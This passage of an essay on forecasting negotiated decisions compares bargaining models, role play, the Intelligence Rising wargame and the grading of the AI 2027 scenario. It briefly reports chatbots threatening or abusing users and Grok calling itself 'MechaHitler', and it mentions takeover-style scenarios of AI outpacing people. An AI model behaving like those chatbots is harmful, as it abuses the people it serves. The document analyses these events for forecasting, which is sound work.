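The ranking of the models depends partly on whether they are graded by median or mean error. On the 37 issues with no earlier policy, the weighted median had the lowest median error of any model, 5 points, but its mean error was 19.8. Issues with only two options, placed at 0 and 100, help explain the gap. If 60% of the weight is behind the option at 100, the weighted median forecasts 100 and is either exactly right or wrong by 100 points, while the weighted mean forecasts 60 and is wrong by 40 or 60 points. The weighted median therefore suits a forecaster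 who wants to be exactly right as often as possible, and the weighted mean suits one who wants to avoid very large errors.

### Is the EU too cooperative?

Bueno de Mesquita considers EU legislation an unfair test of his models because he designed them for disputes in which actors can coerce one another, not for groups that negotiate repeatedly. In 125 of the 162 cases, the EU already had a policy to fall back on if the talks failed. He expected the other 37 to involve harder bargaining. On those, his 2011 model had a mean error of 16.9, compared with 19.4 for the weighted mean.

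This is weak support, because the lead is 2.5 points and each average has a standard error of four to five points, given how much the errors varied across only 37 issues. On the 111 issues that concerned new laws instead of amendments, which he also expected to be more competitive, the lead shrinks to 0.4 points.

His argument is even weaker for the older model. If cooperation explained its poor results, it should have caught up with the weighted mean on the 37 harder issues. Instead, the gap between their mean errors grew from 7.7 to 10 points. The older model's median error did fall by about half, from 20.5 to 10 points, but the weighted mean's also fell, from 14.4 to 8.6.

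He may still be right that the models work better when actors can use force. EU governments don't threaten each other with force over issues like tobacco labels, while several of the CIA's questions were about coups, insurgencies and military bases. But if the EU results don't count, the main evidence for the older model is Feder's evaluation, which nobody outside the agency can repeat.

### The missing resolve scores

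The 2011 model did best on the nine issues with complete data, with a mean error of 8.9 points against 11.8 for the weighted mean. But nine issues are very few, and each average has a standard error of roughly three points, about as large as the difference between them.

Bueno de Mesquita tested how much the resolve scores mattered by replacing them all with 50, as he had to do for the 162 issues. The model's mean error on the same nine issues rose from 8.9 to 22.2, almost twice the weighted mean's error. He concludes that missing data hid much of the model's accuracy in the larger test. This is plausible, but the result also means that the model's success depended on information the weighted mean didn't use. A fairer comparison would also give the resolve scores to a simple formula, such as one that gives more weight to actors who refuse to compromise.

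Bueno de Mesquita ran all these tests on his own model and already knew the outcomes, so he could have made choices that happened to help it. For example, he could base each actor's influence on the EU's voting rules or treat all actors as equals. On the 162 issues, his model's mean error was 25.8 points with the voting rules and 22.8 with equal influence. The weighted mean error fell less, from 23.7 to 22.5. He also has other reasons for preferring equal influence, but he could see that it fitted the results better.

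He also writes that the model became less accurate when he removed the actors' uncertainty about one another, so he had compared at least two versions with past outcomes. A small lead in his own tests is therefore less convincing than the same lead would be on new disputes, though none of this shows that he tuned the model to the EU data.

### Better results from other formulas

Schneider and colleagues' salience-based Nash solution was more accurate than the weighted mean overall and under each of the four combinations of legislative procedure and voting rule they examined. Achen's finding therefore doesn't mean that no model can do better than a simple average. But Schneider and colleagues also compared several models on known outcomes, and the most accurate model in such a comparison usually owes part of its lead to luck.

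They also found that models giving actors extra influence for their power were less accurate on average but relatively good at predicting the exact outcome. Feder's count of bull's eyes and the EU average errors therefore measure different skills.

Another group of political scientists tested seven models on 35 disputed points in the EU's economic reforms between 1997 and 2013, such as how deep a recession must be to excuse a country from the deficit rules. They placed the existing rules at 0 and the most far-reaching proposal at 100:

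| Forecast | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Weighted mean position | 18.5 |
| Voting-procedure model, if failure would be very costly | 20.0 |
| Simple mean position | 20.3 |
| Nash solution, if failure would be very costly | 20.7 |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off actor | 30.7 |
| Voting-procedure model, with the existing rules as the fallback | 31.4 |
| Nash solution, with the existing rules as the fallback | 47.9 |
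| No change | 59.3 |

The weighted mean's error was less than a third of the error from assuming no change. The Nash solution predicted outcomes well or terribly depending on what the researchers assumed would happen if the talks failed. Formally, failure would have left the old rules in place, but during the debt crisis it could have delayed bailouts and broken up the eurozone, so governments were willing to accept reforms they would otherwise have rejected.

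The better of the two voting-procedure models came closer to the outcome than the weighted mean on 18 of the 35 issues and was further away on 11, but it made larger errors when it was wrong. When the researchers added random errors to the actors' positions, it also fell from second place to third from last. This is a serious weakness for real forecasting, where the positions are never exactly known. The averages were much less sensitive to such errors, since overestimating one actor's position tends to offset underestimating another's.

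### From a point to a probability

A decision-maker can't judge how confident to be from a single number on a scale. Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt criticised Bueno de Mesquita's models for ignoring experts' uncertainty about clout, salience and resolve. Bueno de Mesquita replied that he had been rerunning the models with varied inputs for more than ten years to account for this, and that he commonly gives a 95% confidence interval with each forecast.

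His reply is fair about the inputs, but he doesn't report how often the EU outcomes fell inside such intervals. If only 60% did, the forecasts would be badly overconfident even with a low average error. Until someone checks this, a model's past errors are a safer guide. Half of the 2011 model's forecasts on the 162 issues were within 12.7 points of the outcome. If it forecasts 62 in a similar dispute, the odds are therefore roughly even that the outcome will be between 49 and 75.

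### Forecasts made before climate summits

Grist's *Can game theory predict what will happen at the UN climate negotiations* reports that Bueno de Mesquita and the Dutch researcher Frans Stokman each forecast the weak result of the 2009 Copenhagen summit before it happened, so neither could have adjusted his model to fit the outcome. Stokman expected a voluntary agreement that slightly deepened countries' existing pledges, and Bueno de Mesquita expected a "bust". In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita says that most observers were more hopeful when he wrote his forecast. The forecasts were a real success, but they covered only one event, and it can't show which model is better because both got it right.

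Both men were on the team that forecast the outcome of the 2015 Paris climate summit. Pashley's *‘Predictioneers’ forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory* described the project before the talks began. The team surveyed experts and ran two simulations, Bueno de Mesquita's newer model and the exchange model, in which actors trade concessions across issues. After the summit, the researchers compared the forecasts with the text of the agreement.

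The 2016 article *Predicting Paris* reports that the experts' combined forecast was significantly more accurate than their individual forecasts. The difference between the two simulations was not statistically significant. The test was not independent of the models' developers, but its forecasts were made before the outcome, so it is stronger evidence than another hindcast. It also supports Tetlock's point that beating individual experts is a low standard, because averaging their forecasts can do that too.

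### How much the game theory adds

On 63 of the 162 EU issues, Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 model gave the same forecast as the weighted mean of the actors' opening positions, so simulating the negotiations made no difference. For the other 99, he used a statistical procedure to select the forecasts that best explained the outcomes. It selected the weighted mean and dropped his model. When he repeated the procedure on only the issues he considered more competitive, it selected his model instead.

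Even weighting actors' positions by clout and salience may make forecasts only slightly more accurate. In the study of economic reforms, the mean error was 20.3 points without weights and 18.5 with them. That study could hardly have found a large effect of salience, because the researchers used only two levels, 1 and 1.25. Clout may also matter more outside the EU, where formal rules don't protect weak actors.

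Most of the predictive value in these tests therefore seems to come from knowing who the actors are and what they want, and less from modelling their moves. The best evidence that a more sophisticated formula can help is the salience-based Nash solution, which improved on the weighted mean by three points. But in the study of economic reforms, the choice of fallback changed the Nash solution's error by 27 points, so a forecaster may gain more from finding out what happens if talks fail than from choosing a better formula.

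Applying this to AI requires some caution, because the EU's experts knew exactly which governments and institutions would take part, and officials in Brussels could describe most participants' positions. A forecaster may be able to draw up a similar list for an AI law, but would find it much harder for a decision inside a company, where the people who matter may never state their positions publicly.

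Bargaining models don't forecast AI capabilities, and Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, himself considers statistical methods at least as well suited to analysing trends. For a negotiated decision, the weighted mean is a sensible baseline, and a more complicated model should beat it on similar disputes before anyone relies on it.

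## Role play and simulation of the actors

Forecasters can try to predict the outcome of a dispute by asking people to act it out, a method called simulated interaction. Each player receives a role with its own aims and constraints, the players negotiate, and the decision they reach is the forecast. In tests on eight real conflicts, none of them about AI, students who played the parties predicted the actual decision about twice as often as experts in game theory did. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, is mainly a teaching tool and has no comparable forecasting record.

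Someone who forecasts a negotiation by thinking it through has to guess the first offer, the reaction to it, the reply to that reaction and so on. If they have an 80% chance of guessing each of four moves correctly, they have only a 41% chance of getting all four right. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, argues that acting out the moves should give better forecasts because it simulates the whole sequence.

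### Writing the roles and running the sessions

The forecaster starts by describing the dispute, in about a page because Armstrong thinks players can't remember much more. The description covers the parties and their goals, their history, their current positions and the issue they have to decide. Since loaded words can bias the players, he suggests having two researchers write separate descriptions and giving each version to half the groups. The forecaster can also list the possible decisions, which makes the results easier to count but may leave out the decision the real parties eventually make.

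Players read their roles before the description of the situation, because a role changes how people interpret the facts. In one experiment Armstrong cites, 47 pairs learned their roles before reading about a law case and 47 pairs learned them afterwards, and the two groups reached different outcomes. It is less clear whether players should act as they themselves would in that position or as they think the real person would. Armstrong advises running some sessions each way and trusting the forecast less if the results differ. He found little evidence that players need to be experts, or even very similar to the people they represent.

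*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested role play on a nurses' pay dispute in New Zealand. Green put 110 people, most of them students, into 22 groups of five. In each group, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The players wore name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged their own meetings. If the two sides hadn't agreed within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, which imitated the effect of a new employment law. At the end, each player wrote down the group's decision or, if time had run out, the decision they thought the group would have reached. The decisions of 18 of the 22 groups (82%) matched the real agreement.

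The forecaster runs several sessions and uses the share that end in each decision as its probability. If four out of five sessions end in a strike, the forecast is an 80% chance of a strike. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, and more if the results vary a lot. With ten independent sessions and a true probability of 80%, luck would typically move the result by about 13 percentage points. Extra sessions reduce that error, but they don't help if the description is misleading.

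Role play can give a useful probability even when its most common outcome is wrong. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher of its journal. People using unaided judgement gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled, and role play gave 42%. The contract was cancelled. Both methods had made an agreement the likelier result, but the squared error was 0.77 for unaided judgement and 0.34 for role play, and a 42% risk would have been a good reason to prepare for cancellation.

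### Green's experiments

Green's 2002 study compared role play with game theorists' forecasts and unaided judgement for six conflicts. Green emailed 558 game-theory specialists, and 21 of them provided forecasts. Their median experience was about six years, and they spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. The participants who used unaided judgement were mostly students. Everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions. The role players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided participants 28%.

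The game theorists beat the role players on only one of the six conflicts, by 84% to 76%. In that case, a drug company's board had to decide about one of its products, and nobody played the consumers on the other side. Armstrong argued for leaving the case out because the players weren't simulating an interaction between opposing parties. On the other five conflicts, the game theorists were right 28% of the time, the unaided participants 27% and the role players 61%.

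Leaving out a case after seeing the results is risky, and here it removed nearly all of the game theorists' advantage over people with no training. But the reason for leaving it out follows from the theory behind the method, and the role players had a large lead with or without that case.

Two commentaries published with the study suggested that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast. They were an employee's pay grievance, a takeover battle between two American telephone companies, and a dispute in 1975 between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. He disguised the names and excluded anyone who recognised a case. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts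 for all eight interactive conflicts:

| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' demands for government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Plan to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steelmaker's investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
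| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role players did better than the game theorists in all eight. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about once in 256 tries. Before Green presented his findings to various groups, he asked 77 people in his audiences how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median guesses put game theorists first at 50%, followed by role players at 40% and unaided novices at 30%.

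Taking the most common decision across the role-play sessions improved the forecasts further. That decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common choice was correct in three. In the takeover battle, only four of the ten groups reached the real decision, but it was still the most common because the other six were split among the remaining options. The forecast was wrong only for the artists' protest, where the most common decision was similar to the real one. Thirteen of the 14 groups chose either the real decision or a similar one.

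The same data give a rough test of each method's probabilities, if the share of its forecasts that picked the actual decision is treated as the probability it gave that decision. Role play then has a mean logarithmic score of about 0.54, where lower is better. Giving every option an equal chance would score 1.29. The unaided students score worse than that, at 1.42, because at least 85% of them chose wrongly in three of the conflicts. The game theorists' score is infinite because none of their seven forecasts for the takeover was right.

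### Experts and analogies

Knowing more about conflicts didn't help much on its own. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compares 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts. The experts were only slightly better, and neither group did much better than guessing. Experience didn't help the game theorists either. Those with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, and the rest 29%.

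Experts did better when they used structured analogies, which means systematically looking for similar past conflicts and forecasting from how those ended. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003) tested the method with 41 conflict specialists. Of the 60 forecasts they made alone with this method, 45% were correct, compared with about a third of forecasts by experts who used no formal method. Role play was still more accurate, at 62%.

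One person can use analogies without assembling a group of players. But analogies need comparable cases, and Armstrong considers extrapolating from them unsuitable for new situations. A forecaster could find many precedents for a pay dispute at an AI company, but few for a government deciding to take over a company that is about to build AGI.

### Objections to the experiments

Eight conflicts are a small sample, and the researchers may have picked them because their outcomes were surprising, which would make experts look worse than they usually are. Green checked whether role play helped only where the game theorists did badly. Role play reduced the game theorists' error by 49% on the four conflicts they found easiest and by 45% on the four hardest. That makes this kind of bias less likely, but the eight conflicts may still be atypical.

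The lists of options made the task easier than real forecasting. Green and his colleagues compiled six of the eight lists after the conflicts had ended, so they knew which decision to include. In a live dispute, the parties may settle on something nobody listed. Even so, in three of the conflicts, most of the five people who compared the options with the real decision thought that none fully matched it.

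The most serious objection is that the experiments tested game theorists more than game theory. Green found no evidence that any of them had built a formal model, so the results are weak evidence about the accuracy of computed models such as Bueno de Mesquita's. In Green's first study, five economics students rated how much knowledge of game theory the game theorists showed in explaining their forecasts. Forecasts with higher-rated explanations were right 48% of the time and the others 33%, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

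The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". Other game theorists do recommend it for this, so Green had good reason to test it. Green replied to the commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), where he maintained that their concerns didn't threaten his conclusion. He added that if game theory can't forecast, its other uses may be ill founded, and he invited its advocates to repeat his research.

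An independent repetition would be especially valuable because the evidence comes from very few researchers. Armstrong had promoted role play for years and supplied four of the first six conflicts, along with much of the data. He also discloses that, with the editor's permission, he told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Armstrong argues that the design favoured the game theorists, since they had volunteered and knew Green would publish their names, while many of the role players were students who happened to be in class. That is a fair point, but both researchers expected role play to do better. In 2005 Green could find no other research comparing these methods on real conflicts.

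The time role play takes is not a strong argument against it. Green estimated that ten role-play forecasts would take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 to write the description, compared with about 42 hours for ten forecasts by unaided students.

### More than two parties

Armstrong expects role play to work best when two parties are in conflict and face a large change. With many parties, it is hard to make the simulation resemble the real situation. Students at Washington and Lee University have held mock conventions since 1908 to predict whom the party out of power would nominate for president. From 1936, when opinion polling began, until 1984, they were right eight times out of 12, no better than picking the candidate who led the polls at about the same time.

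This is a problem for AI forecasts, where the outcome may depend on several companies and at least two governments. A dispute between one company and one regulator would be closer to the conflicts Green tested.

### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing the game Intelligence Rising in the late 2010s. Players usually form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI technologies and chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything. Teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others will do, and can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military,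 diplomatic and cyber power. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and four were with groups from AI companies.

An earlier version of the paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, lists twelve recurring patterns, including these:

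- Teams spy on one another and carry out cyberattacks, often to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) or secret algorithms.
- Companies emphasise safety when they talk to governments but often give it low priority internally.
- American companies side with the United States and Chinese companies with China, and the side that is losing the race often uses military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.
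- Several teams often reach the most advanced level of AI at the same time.
- Governments act slowly and mostly react to events.
- Cooperation usually requires government intervention, such as nationalising a company, and deception is common even after an agreement.
- Disruptions to the supply of chips slow AI progress but don't stop it.

Some of these patterns partly reflect the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments act early. Governments fall behind in most games, which shows that players seldom avoid an outcome the designers built in. The game's predefined technology levels also set the speed of AI progress, so the game can't provide independent evidence about when advanced AI will arrive.

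The facilitators also had a lot of influence, because they decided on the spot whether an attempt to nationalise a company succeeded or how safe an advanced AI system was. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so the list of patterns depends partly on their memory. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth and were already interested in AI risk. Officials or executives with other views might have played differently.

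### Why the patterns can't be scored

The list of patterns gives no dates or probabilities and uses words such as "often" and "typically", so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Many of the patterns also concern a race to AI far more advanced than today's. A real government's slow reaction to a new AI system would fit the list, but someone who had never taken part in the role play could easily have predicted it.

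To make other tabletop exercises on AI scorable as forecasts, including RAND's and those behind the scenario AI 2027, the organisers would also have to choose an upcoming decision, list its possible outcomes, run several sessions with separate groups and publish the share of groups that reached each outcome before the real decision. For example, ten groups could play a company and a regulator negotiating over a delayed model release. If seven groups agreed on a release within three months, the forecast would be a 70% chance of release in that time. A single long game about the next decade provides little evidence about how likely any of its events is, because it produces one detailed story in which the events all depend on one another.

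A game can be useful without being an accurate forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed theirs primarily for teaching, and distinguish several uses of policy games, such as finding out how experts think a problem will develop, comparing decisions under different conditions and looking for new options. A player who has to defend a rival's interests may notice a move they would otherwise have missed. To show that this helps, researchers would need to test whether players make better decisions afterwards, not whether the game's ending comes true.

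Games can also reveal outcomes that people don't want to consider. Armstrong recounts that senior US officers used role play to test the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail. The president chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. In New Zealand, executives of the electricity company Contact Energy played the managers of rival generating companies after the government split up the industry. The executives ignored the results because they differed so much from what they believed. One manager later told Green that the exercise had correctly predicted what happened. Both accounts are retrospective, and people are less likely to retell games that produced false warnings.

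### Language models as players

Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that some of the newest wargames have begun to use AI. If language models played the roles, a forecaster could run hundreds of sessions for little money and vary the description each time. But sessions with the same model would share its assumptions, so they would not be independent forecasts. If the errors in any two sessions had a correlation of 0.5, a hundred sessions would carry only about as much information as two independent ones. Using different models would help only to the extent that their errors differed.

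Green's eight conflicts would now be a poor test of such a system. He published the outcomes, so a model may have learned them in training and could recognise a case despite the changed names. A fairer test would give models and people the same roles in disputes that are still open, then compare the choices of each with the eventual decisions. Checking only whether the models agree with the human players wouldn't be enough, since both could be wrong about what a real government or company will do.

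## Written scenarios and how AI 2027 was graded

A scenario forecast describes the future as a dated story in which each event leads to the next. Its writers make every decision, whereas in a tabletop exercise the players do. The best-known scenario about AI is AI 2027, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. When its authors graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. In November 2026 they concluded that actual progress had moved ahead of the story on one important measure.

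### How writers build a scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI.

Trends supply a scenario's numbers, such as how much computing power companies have each year, and assumed events are its turning points. In AI 2027, for example, the fictional company OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, a model that is great at helping with AI research, in late 2025. What happens next depends on the company's goals. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research because it wants to beat both China and its American rivals. The same model could have led to a very different 2026 if OpenBrain had mainly wanted to sell subscriptions.

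A scenario therefore combines trend extrapolation with actor-based forecasting, and a mistake in either affects everything that follows. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings that start from roughly the same premises, one in which the race continues and one in which there is a slowdown.

The title "AI 2027" gives a misleading idea of when its team expected AGI. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was the single most likely year when they published, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

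### Twenty likely steps

Every detail that writers add to a story makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has 20 steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all 20 happen is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

This is called the conjunction problem, and it doesn't make the individual steps bad forecasts. If the 20 steps are independent, the writer should still expect 18 of them to happen. Graders therefore learn much more from checking each step than from asking whether the whole story came true.

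Choosing the most likely next event each time also tends to make a story move too fast, because delays can be much longer than the most likely one. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. If the writer always picks the more likely delay, the story will span 30 months. But the most likely total is 54 months, because the most likely number of slow steps is four. The chance that all ten steps are fast is only 0.6%.

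Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, asked Kokotajlo why anyone should trust a forecast that reads like science fiction. Kokotajlo agreed that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and said that scenarios should complement ordinary forecasts. Writing out each step can show that a possibility is more plausible than it sounded, or that it has plot holes nobody can fix. It also helps people who disagree about an abstract term such as "fast takeoff" see what each of them means.

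Writing a scenario can also raise questions that nobody has asked yet. For his first, Kokotajlo had to decide what chatbots would say about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would first make them deny having any, and that market forces would later favour more nuanced answers. He now thinks this guess was partly right but gave market forces too much weight.

These benefits come from making assumptions explicit, so a scenario can provide them even if it doesn't come true, as long as readers treat it as one possibility among many. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, who dismissed AI 2027 as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". That criticism doesn't identify which step is wrong, though a detailed scenario makes it possible to do so.

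### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo published his first scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He says he mostly asked what the obvious next step would be. Models that could predict text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves before answering, and then work in groups that checked one another's output. He took the growth in model size from trends in Ajeya Cotra's work. His interview with Collier covers these predictions:

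| Prediction | What happened | Verdict | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models earn back their training costs within about a year (2023) | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed about $2 billion by the end of 2023 | Right | Demand |
| Developers gain more from letting models work longer than from making them bigger (2025) | Reasoning models and agents spread | Right | Technology |
| The age of the AI assistant begins (2026) | It did, according to both Collier and Kokotajlo | Right | Technology |
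| The United States and China clash over chip exports (2024) | The clash came in 2022 | Right event, wrong date | Governments' choices |
| Companies create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy (2025) | Agents arrived, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research | Right result, wrong route | Technology |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | Nearly all were late, and the shortage got worse | Wrong | Construction and demand |
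| AI propaganda spreads, and political groups split into separate internets (2024–26) | Neither happened on anything like the predicted scale | Mostly wrong | People's choices |
| Assistants play video games with their users (2026) | Companies didn't make this a selling point | Wrong | Companies' choices |

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and often betray them. An AI called Cicero played it well in 2022, three years earlier than the story predicted, but Kokotajlo recalls that it matched people only when they didn't know they were playing against an AI. He had correctly predicted that developers would combine language models with the methods used to train game-playing AI, but he took the idea too literally.

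The propaganda prediction failed for a different reason. Kokotajlo seems to have misjudged what companies and political groups would want, since he thinks AI could have done much of what he described. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and to moderate political speech accordingly. He assumed that they would use AI to do more of this, and that conservatives would leave and build their own platforms. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some companies began supporting Donald Trump.

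He isn't certain he was wrong, because the people running propaganda campaigns don't publish their results. AI's effect on opinion could be negligible or as large as he predicted without anyone knowing which, so graders may not be able to fully settle the prediction.

The misses can't be sorted cleanly into errors about technology and errors about people. The export controls were a government decision, and Kokotajlo foresaw the conflict but not how soon it would come. The video-game prediction failed for economic reasons. Processing a game's images is expensive, and he admits that he should have estimated whether the extra revenue would cover it.

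*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post by an outside grader on the forum LessWrong, grades 35 predictions the essay made for 2022 to 2024. By the yearly counts, 19 were completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share that was completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The grader had the impression that specific technical claims did better than broad claims about society, and that the essay underestimated AI's capabilities.

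The grader spent about an hour on these grades, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on AI 2027. Graders can disagree. The post rates the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive, while Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones.

The essay is still good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading. It is weaker evidence for AI 2027, partly because people remember the essay because it turned out well and forget similar essays that failed. Kokotajlo thinks AI 2027 was easier in that it looked less far ahead, but harder in that it describes more technological changes, including AI that automates its own development.

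### Turning a metric into a pace

AI 2027 contains many more numbers than the earlier essay. Its authors compare them with reality by estimating a pace for each metric:

pace = scenario time whose predicted value reality has reached ÷ time elapsed

A pace of 1 means the metric is on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario has the leading AI company reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about 2.5 months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October 2025, after about six months, so the pace is 2.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.42. The authors' figure was 0.44, and the difference could come from the exact dates used.

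When the actual value falls between two predicted values, the grader has to estimate when the scenario would have reached it. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13. If the predicted rise was a straight line, progress was 0.19 times as fast as predicted (2.5 ÷ 13).

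AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers 15 quantitative predictions in several categories. These five measures had very different paces:

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| 80% task horizon | Two versions of the predicted curve | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
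| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Rising from the authors' estimate for early 2025 | About at that estimate in late 2025 | 0.17 |

The task horizon has two paces because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The horizon was behind schedule on that graph but slightly ahead of a central curve from the model that the authors had meant to plot. A strict grader would use the graph because readers saw it, though someone testing the authors' understanding could reasonably use the model.

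### What the 65% means

The authors averaged the measures within each category and then combined the categories, which gave a pace of 58% to 66%, depending on the method. They summarise this as roughly 65%. Treating the 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they rejected this because seven of the 15 are about computing power, which they consider less central to tracking progress.

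This is a sensible reason, but the choice has a large effect on the forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. Dividing 33 months by each pace gives a new date:

| Way of averaging | Pace | Date the story would end |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the category averages | 0.58 | End of 2029 |
| The authors' summary | 0.65 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 0.75 | December 2028 |
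| Median of the 15 predictions | 0.84 | July 2028 |

At 65% of AI 2027's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors pushed the period back to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly.

The average pace is hard to interpret because the paces of the individual metrics range from 0.17 to above 1. A company's valuation depends on investors, while a benchmark score may rise slowly because it is close to its ceiling. The average mostly reflects how much weight the authors gave each metric. It is useful as a rough summary of whether the scenario was running late, but calculating a precise date from it would require much stronger assumptions.

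A pace is also not very informative when the starting value is wrong. Suppose a scenario predicts that AI will make researchers 1.2 times as fast at the start of a year and 1.4 times as fast at the end. The actual figure rises from 1.0 to 1.2. This increase matches the predicted one, but the calculated pace is zero because the figure has only just reached the scenario's starting value.

Something similar explains the very low grade for AI's effect on research, or "uplift". An uplift of 2 means that the work goes twice as fast. After the scenario was written, METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025 as a result. The project says that uplift still rose significantly during 2025, and that the grade is therefore arguably too harsh. But the starting level was part of the forecast, and the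 error matters because AI's effect on research drives everything else in the scenario.

### Predictions without numbers

AI 2027's authors judged most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. As predicted, companies launched agents that could use a computer to shop or book travel, and these struggled to attract many users. Coding agents improved and spread, but less through workplace chat programs such as Slack than the scenario had suggested.

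These grades are less informative than the numbers. AI 2027 predicted that AI companies would have written specifications for how their models should behave, but its authors acknowledge that this was already true when they published it. Other predictions used words such as "unreliable" or "frequently", which allow a generous reading. AI 2027 also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or abused users without prompting. In 2025 xAI's Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it. The authors call this a potential counterexample but don't settle whether the prediction failed.

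The clearest prediction about competition between companies was wrong. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors estimate that the real lead among the top American companies is two months or less. A smaller lead could change later decisions in the story, because a company that is nine months ahead could stop for three months to make its models safer and still be first, but not if it were only one month ahead.

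The 2025 section contains almost nothing about what governments would decide. It mentions competition with China and has OpenBrain reassure the American government about safety, but neither tests the authors' ability to predict laws or treaties. The good qualitative grades therefore mainly reflect predictions about AI products and how people would use them.

### Who did the grading

The authors graded their own work and chose the categories and averaging method after the results were known, which gave them a lot of freedom. In their favour, they published the individual grades and alternative averages, and the average they emphasised was one of the least flattering. The qualitative grades deserve more caution, because no fixed rule determined what counted as on pace.

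*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from autumn 2025, was more favourable. It found that the predictions for August had essentially all come true by the end of September, about one month late. The scenario began in April, so roughly five months of its events took six months in reality, a pace of 0.83. The check describes these as the easiest predictions to verify.

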